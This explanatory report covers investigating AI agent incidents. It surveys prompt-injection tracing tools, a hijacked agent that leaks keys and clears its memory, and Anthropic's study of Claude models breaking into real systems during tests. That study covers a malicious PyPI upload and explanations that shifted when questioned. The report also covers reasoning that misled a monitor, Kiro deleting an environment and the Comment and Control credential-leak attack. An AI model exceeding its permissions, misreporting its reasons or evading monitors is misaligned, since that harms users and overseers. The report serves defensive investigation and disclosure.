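5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, fit a linear equation, b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, that predicts the log-odds from the sources kept.

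Each weight wᵢ is the score of source i. For example, if keeping one sentence raises the output's probability from 1% to 90% whatever else is present, its weight is ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 6.8.

In one example, ContextCite fitted 98 weights, one for each sentence in the context, using only 32 measurements. Fitting that many weights would normally take at least 98 measurements. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to zero. This works when only a few sentences matter, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues usually found. In their tests of prompt injection, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time.

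ContextCite looks for text that caused an output, whereas an ordinary citation identifies text that supports it. This is useful in a security investigation because an injected instruction can cause a false statement without supporting it.

### Repeated and divided instructions

An attacker can make an output harder to trace by repeating an instruction across several passages. The simplest tracing method, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and checks whether the output changes. If five passages contain the same instruction, removing one changes little because the other four remain. Giving the model only one passage at a time makes repeated instructions easy to find, but this method fails when two passages cause the output only in combination.

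Shapley values deal with both problems by averaging a passage's effect over many combinations of the others, but this is slow. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by scoring groups of passages. To find the five most influential passages, it divides the context into ten groups, keeps the five with the highest scores, splits each in half and repeats until each group contains one passage.

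*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it generates text. It considers only the five highest-weighted tokens in each passage, since the rest add noise. It repeats the calculation on 30 random samples of the passages, so that attention is divided among fewer copies of the same instruction.

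The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on documents averaging about 11,000 words, each with an instruction inserted five times. Precision is the share of returned passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method returned.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| One passage at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
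| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 |

Recall could not reach 1 because each method returned only five passages and some instructions were split across two. ContextCite did worse here than in its own tests, probably because the instruction was repeated. It also used 500 measurements per output to match TracLLM's compute use.

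Testing one passage at a time seems to give the best results for the compute it uses, but only when each passage can cause the output on its own. In the TracLLM paper's test with two passages that worked only together, this method's recall fell to 14%, compared with 95% for TracLLM.

### Tracing under attack and through closed models

An attacker who knows about the tracing method may try to hide from it. AttnTrace tested this with malicious text optimised to control the answer while attracting little of the model's attention. The method still ranked that text first in every successful attack. This is encouraging, but the test used one malicious passage and one small model.

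Splitting an instruction into four pieces worked better. When AttnTrace returned five passages, it found 77% to 87% of the pieces, depending on the dataset. When it returned ten, it found 88% to 98%, but more than half of the ten were harmless.

Customers of closed models can't see the attention weights. *AttnTrace* used Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in to trace the outputs of other models. The stand-in found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's outputs, compared with 93% for Llama's own. These passages were blunt instructions to give a particular answer, which a small model can recognise as relevant. A stand-in may do worse when the larger model responds to something subtle. *AttriBoT* (2024) also found that smaller stand-ins gave less faithful results.

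A ranking always puts some passage first, even if no text caused the output. AttnTrace returns a fixed number of passages and does not attempt to trace behaviour to a model's training. Investigators should therefore remove the top-ranked passages and replay the run to see whether the output changes. In the AttnTrace tests on Llama, removing the top five passages reduced the success rate of a basic attack from 77% to 1%.

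Newer tools trace individual actions. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AttnLocate, which uses attention to find the exact words that led to a tool call, then checks whether their source had the authority to request it. It caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. It needs access to the model's internals, so customers can't run it on a hosted model.

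*AgentSentry* (2026) describes two related defences. CausalArmor removes untrusted passages to measure their influence. Before each tool call, AttriGuard reruns the agent with outside text weakened.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

When several agents work together, investigators also need to know which agent made the decisive mistake, and when. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. It tests whether a method can find the earliest step at which correcting the agent's mistake would have turned the failure into a success.

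The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the exact step only 14.2%. Models were better at finding the agent when given the whole log, and better at finding the step when they checked one step at a time. An investigator can use the named agent as a lead, but should replay the run with the named step corrected before accepting that step as the cause.

More recent research has done much better on the narrower problem of finding where an injection entered a single agent's log. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a repository. A malicious instruction on the download page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, read the user's email and clear its own memory, while carrying on with the real task. An investigator may notice only the cleared memory, but the urgent job is to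 find and revoke the key.

Those actions share no data, so tracing data flow would not connect them. AgentTracer uses the agent's recorded reasoning to determine which earlier text prompted each tool call. It marks calls that the user's request did not authorise, then follows the marked calls backwards from the suspicious one. If the chain begins with outside content, AgentTracer reports an injection. Otherwise, it does not report one, because the agent may have misunderstood the task or made an error.

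In a comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the exact log line where the injection entered in 94% of cases. Codex and OpenClaw, two general-purpose agents reading the raw logs, did so in 70% and 69%. AgentTracer also recovered 88% of the malicious tool calls, while Codex and OpenClaw recovered fewer than half. AuthGraph detected every attack but located only 68% of the entry points.

The tracing tests used only successful injections, so they do not show how often AgentTracer would attribute an agent's own mistake to outside text. In 100 logs without injections, Yao and colleagues found that 25 of 394 steps departed from the user's request. AgentTracer also wrongly marked 13 of the 369 legitimate steps, although one wrong mark does not necessarily lead it to report an injection.

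AgentTracer also assumes that nobody has altered the log and that the agent's reasoning is available. Linking tool calls only by their order reduced accuracy from 91% to 74%. Many harnesses do not record the reasoning, and even when they do, it may not reflect why the model acted.

### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left that access open.

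In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three incidents. At the time, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning regularly described the real internet as a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that explanation and treated the misconfiguration and the models' conduct as separate failures.

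Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, so the misconfiguration was a cause. To study the models' conduct, its researchers replayed the transcripts with different models. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. When they replayed the turn where it committed to this plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so every time. The misconfiguration was the same in every replay, so it can't explain the difference. However, these replays covered only one turn, and Opus 5 was continuing from another model's decisions.

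Another incident supports the distinction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it that access.

The researchers also edited the evidence in the transcripts to find out what the models were responding to. When they made the signs of a real system clearer just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

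Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It had attacked a real company with a name very similar to the fictional target's, and it had identified the company as real.

| Change to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Replays in which it accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Banner forbidding access | 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

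Evidence that access was forbidden had a large effect, while extra evidence that the company was real had almost none. The original instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise, so this ambiguity was probably part of the cause. Another part of the explanation is that Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission without checking.

Chance also affected whether an internal research model stopped its attack. In the original run, it stopped when it recognised a real company, but when the researchers replayed the transcript from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

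Anthropic found no single root cause in Mythos 5's training for its tendency to explain away evidence. However, a version trained with more exercises in respecting limits averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Training therefore probably contributed, but this does not fully explain why the tendency was so strong.

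These findings warrant caution because simulated tool results can't fully reproduce the original environment, and AI models graded most of the results. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although it has given METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, access for a separate investigation. The first search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed one incident. A later scan of about 481 million found no others of similar severity.

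### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

The simplest way to investigate an agent's action is to ask the agent why it took it. The answer is easy to get and often plausible, but the model generates it as new text in response to the question, and it can change with the question's wording.

When Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript and asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always answered that it had no permission. Neither answer reliably shows why the model acted, since the follow-up question may have prompted the second answer.

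Mythos 5's answers also changed, from acknowledging possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally to 27% when told that its answer was a private note. When it had admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% when asked why it was going ahead.

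The reasoning a model writes while it works is better evidence than an explanation it gives later, because no investigator has influenced it. But it may leave out what affected the model. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the tool results one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

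This reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the reasoning, and about 50% when its input included only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. Investigators can do the same by having one person judge the actions before reading the model's explanation.

An attacker can directly influence a model's explanation of its output. TracLLM reports that GPT-4o, when asked to cite the passages that had led to an output, found 60% of the malicious ones in one dataset. This fell to 36% when the malicious passages also included an instruction not to cite them.

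Anthropic's researchers nevertheless say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. They are less sure how to interpret replays and measurements of the model's internal activity. The explanations are therefore worth reading carefully, but a replay tests a cause more directly because it changes one thing and measures the effect. If an agent says that issue 187 persuaded it to disable the tests, investigators should treat that as a suggestion for what to remove in the next replay.

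### When to record "undetermined"

When the evidence does not favour one cause over the others, the right verdict is "undetermined", even if an injection seems likely. This often happens when the original conditions can no longer be reproduced, for example because the provider has retired the model or because nobody saved a web page that the agent read.

Replays may also fail to reproduce the action. If the agent had left the tests alone in all 40 runs, with and without issue 187, the original action could have been a rare chance result, or the replays could be missing whatever caused it. An action with a 1% chance per run would be absent from all 40 replays about 67% of the time. More runs may help reproduce a rare action, but they won't restore a missing condition.

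In other cases, investigators can't separate two possible causes. If the harness and model changed on the same day and the old model works only with the old harness, they can replay the old pair or the new pair. A difference in output would show that the update mattered, but not which part of it caused the difference.

Investigators should reach a separate verdict on each question. In the worked example, they can conclude that issue 187 greatly increased the chance that the new snapshot would disable the tests, and that the old snapshot was much less susceptible. They cannot tell from the replays whether the stranger intended this, because an honest complaint and a deliberate injection with the same wording would produce the same results.

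## Responding to an incident and deciding who is responsible

Investigators may never learn whether the person who opened an issue meant to hijack an agent, and maintainers have to respond before they know. If a token may have leaked, they should assume an attacker has it and replace it, because replacing it takes little work and a stolen token that stays active can let an attacker compromise a release.

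### The order of the response

1. Stop the workflow. The maintainers disable it and cancel any runs still in progress, because a hijacked job could receive the replacement credentials and leak those too. They then copy the logs, the text that triggered the run and the caches. They need to be quick, because an attacker can tidy up. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, points out that someone who steals a secret through a pull request's title can afterwards restore an innocent title and delete the bot's comment.

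2. Revoke every credential the runner could reach, and test that each one is dead. The list includes tokens in the runner's memory and any that another service issued in exchange for the workflow's identity token. To test a credential, the maintainers make a harmless request with it and confirm that the service refuses. Cline skipped this test after deleting the wrong npm token, and someone published with the one that survived.

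3. Clear the caches before any job builds a new release. Otherwise a build from clean source could restore the attacker's file, which could then read the new credentials. Revocation comes first because an attacker with a working token might be able to poison the cache again.

4. Compare every release with its source, starting from the day the flaw appeared. Cline's vulnerable workflow was live for 50 days, so a check of the latest release alone would have missed most of the exposure. A valid provenance record is not enough here, as the TanStack packages showed, and an important package deserves an independent rebuild.

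5. Warn users. They need to know which versions are affected, how to remove them and which of their own credentials to replace. If the maintainers already know that one release is malicious, they should withdraw it and warn people at once, then add any other versions that the comparison turns up.

6. Restore the model only with changed permissions. A stranger can post the same text again, and a sterner prompt leaves the same tools within reach. Before switching the model back on, the maintainers should repeat the attack in a disposable copy of the repository.

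Some agents are useful even though they can change very little. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. One Sunday night, it wrote a diagnosis within 14 minutes of an alarm, and the engineer on call decided what to do.

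### Why the cause does not settle responsibility

Replaying the pipeline run can show that a bad patch would not have appeared without issue 187, without the new model snapshot, or with a narrower token. In that case, the issue, the snapshot and the token's broad permissions are all causes, but nobody is to blame just for supplying one. Responsibility also depends on what each party knew, what it could have changed and what others could reasonably expect of it.

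An attacker who deliberately plants an instruction is responsible for the damage, even if a maintainer was careless. But attackers are often impossible to identify. For example, nobody has publicly named the person who published the unauthorised Cline release. In practice, users therefore depend on the duties placed on the other parties for protection.

The workflow's owner usually bears the most responsibility. The owner chooses who can start the agent, which tools it gets and which credentials are available on the runner, and is best placed to know that a token for nightly releases can also publish production releases. Cline bears more responsibility because it also had more than five weeks of private warnings. An owner who copied GitHub's flawed official template bears less, because owners have reason to trust an official example.

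Harness makers control the default settings, so one fix by them can protect thousands of projects. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic told users that the tool has only the permissions they grant it, and that they are responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. This division of responsibility is fair for permissions that users can see. But no project owner had granted the web access that Meged found among Claude Code's defaults, so Anthropic was responsible for finding and fixing that flaw. The documentation is not a contract, and who pays for damage depends on the customer's agreement and the law that applies to it.

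Only the model's provider can train the model to resist injections, and it is the first to learn when a new version behaves differently. It is therefore reasonable to expect the provider to publish attack success rates and announce changes. But the provider should not be held responsible for every successful injection, because the same model error may add a wrong label in one workflow and leak a publishing key in another. The provider and the harness maker may also be different companies. For example, Kiro sends requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese developers, according to Somarouthu.

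The person who approves a change is often the last one able to stop it. An approver who merges an obvious backdoor without reading the change has clearly failed in their duty. But an approver who read the page as GitHub displayed it could not have seen instructions in a hidden comment. Approvers are also responsible only for what they had the time and knowledge to check, so an organisation that sends one engineer hundreds of agent-written changes a day shares the blame for what gets through.

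### The dispute over Kiro and the AWS interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had been involved in at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* summarises the report. In mid-December 2025, engineers let the AI agent Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, and AWS has not published its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

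Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false. The Decoder reports a narrower denial from Amazon, that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. The two statements are compatible only if the second incident happened outside AWS or Amazon was not counting internal systems.

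Amazon and the Financial Times disagree less about the December event than the headlines suggest. Amazon does not deny that Kiro was involved, but calls its involvement a coincidence. It also told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Neither point contradicts the newspaper's account, because an agent can choose to delete an environment only if its role permits deletion.

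Amazon mainly argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have run into the same problem. That is true of the misconfigured role, but the role only made the deletion possible. If most engineers given the same task and role would have made a small edit instead, then Kiro's choice was also a cause.

The internal report could settle much of this if it includes the engineer's request, the role's permissions and Kiro's log. The most important question is whether the engineer asked for the environment to be recreated, or saw that step in a plan and approved it. Amazon's account is the better one if so, but the newspaper's is better if the engineer asked for something smaller and Kiro chose deletion by itself. Amazon could also replay the task in a copy of the environment, with the original role and with a corrected one, and count how often Kiro tries to delete the copy. The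 corrected role would presumably block every deletion, but the number of attempts would still show whether Kiro tends to choose deletion.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To support this, it would have to publish the number of incidents per change, with and without AI, for changes of similar risk.

Other public material adds little. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) lists the event as an AI incident, but its AI-generated summary describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised, whereas the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed them.

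In March, Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week, which led to a similar argument. According to CNBC reporting described by Fortune (2026), internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon attributed that one incident to an engineer acting on inaccurate advice. By that account, both the engineer and the source of the advice contributed to the incident.

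For Amazon's customers, the dispute over Kiro hardly affects who is responsible. Amazon made the agent, set up the role and employed the engineer, so any "user error" was Amazon's own. The outcome matters more to other companies that run Kiro, because they need to know whether it tends to delete things.

After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it had not been mandatory before. In December 2026, KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported that AWS was previewing separate identities for agents. With these, a team could give an agent less access than the engineer who starts it has.

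### Comment and Control

A vendor that learns of a flaw in its agent before anyone exploits it has to decide whether to tell users. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack method he developed with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. In each case, text in a pull request or issue made the agent reveal credentials through GitHub itself, so the attacker needed no server to receive them.

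The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the companies responded. Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. In November the company raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, paid him $100 and added a warning to its documentation. GitHub first said the Copilot problem was a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March. According to Lyons, Google paid $1,337. None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability.

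The vendors have said little about why. None of them answered Lyons's questions. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that GitHub told the researchers the behaviour was a known architectural limitation. Anthropic's position has to be inferred from its *claude-code-security-review*, which warns that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and suitable only for trusted pull requests. This suggests that Anthropic would consider running it on a stranger's change to be misuse.

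The Next Web suggests another reason, that prompt injection comes from the model's behaviour and so fits badly into a system built for faults in code. This excuse is unconvincing, because the nnU-Net workflow received a CVE for such an injection, and an advisory need only name the affected versions, the conditions for an attack and what users should change.

The lack of a published vulnerability identifier did most harm to careful users. Anthropic's example configuration for the security reviewer follows the main branch of the tool's repository, so projects that copied it received later fixes automatically. But projects that had pinned the tool to an exact commit, as security guides recommend, stayed on the vulnerable version. Vulnerability scanners could not flag that version because they check for published identifiers. Guan told Lyons that he knew some users were still on such versions.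 A warning in the documentation reaches people who are installing the tool, but not those who installed it a year ago.

It is unclear how many of these users an outsider could attack. Anthropic's example runs on the `pull_request` event, which withholds secrets from forks, so a project that kept this trigger was exposed mainly to people who could already create branches in its repository.

Upgrading would not have removed the problem either. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had blocked a single command and Google had added more instructions to Gemini's prompt. Both agents kept the rest of their tools. He had not tried to fully bypass Anthropic's fix, but expected the method to work with different wording. An advisory would still have helped by telling owners to remove the tools and secrets the agent did not need.

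### Later advisories, and flaws that vendors call features

Disclosure has improved since then. Nine days after Lyons's article, Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI and its GitHub action with the maximum severity of 10.0 (reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026). It covered ways to bypass the harness's rules on trusted folders and permitted tools. In June, GitHub assigned a CVE to the flaw that let Claude Code leak data through Hugging Face, as MITRE's official record shows. Anthropic gained the authority to assign CVEs itself on 28 July, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). This should make disclosure faster, but it also gives the company more influence over which of its products' behaviours count as flaws.

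People already disagree about who is responsible. Vulners lists CVE-2026-35022, a report about Claude Code, as rejected. The stated reason is that the behaviour was intended, since the tool's help text warns users to run its non-interactive mode only in trusted directories. NIST's entry for CVE-2026-35021, which concerns commands hidden in file paths, is labelled "Disputed". The reason for the rejection is sound for someone working on their own code, but much less satisfactory for a pipeline, where the agent has to run unattended and an outsider's pull request can make the directory untrusted. A documented danger can still need an advisory if many people use the product in the way the documentation warns against.

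A team that pins its harness should therefore not rely on a scanner alone. Someone has to read the release notes for each new version and check from time to time whether the security warnings in the documentation have changed.

### Reporting duties under EU law

The European Union now requires some disclosure. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software, and its first reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Before then, companies mostly shared such information voluntarily, according to *Get Ready* (2026) by the law firm Skadden. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027 (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026).

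According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident.

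The manufacturer files each report once, through a shared online platform. The report goes simultaneously to the national incident response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and, except in special circumstances, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under Article 14(8) of the Act, the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

Suppose a company discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December that a hijacked agent has put malicious code into its released software. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The team may still be comparing releases on Thursday and will probably not have finished its replays. It should report what it knows and assign the reporting to someone who is not revoking tokens.

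Some events in this field would not have to be reported. TechTarget explains that a vulnerability is actively exploited when attackers have used it in a real attack, and that severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product. Guan's demonstrations were research, so they alone would not have triggered the reporting duty even if it had existed in April. An incident like Cline's is harder to classify, because someone added a package without authorisation but the package was harmless. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering a voluntary report when the classification is uncertain.

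The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before the Act's main rules apply, and it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting them. However, manufacturers only have to report what they know about, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that they do not have to search their old products for exploited flaws. A company that keeps no run records may therefore learn of fewer events it would have to report. This gives companies a reason not to keep such records, although their customers would suffer the consequences.

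One attack can create reporting duties for two companies. If an attacker exploits a flaw in a coding agent's harness to alter another firm's product, that firm may have to report a severe incident, and the harness's maker may have to report an exploited vulnerability. The Act applies to manufacturers that supply software commercially and has a separate category for open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source projects. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says that stewards will use the platform "once applicable", while manufacturers have had to use it since September. Volunteers who maintain a small library without selling it generally have no duty to report under the Act, even if thousands of companies install what their pipeline publishes.
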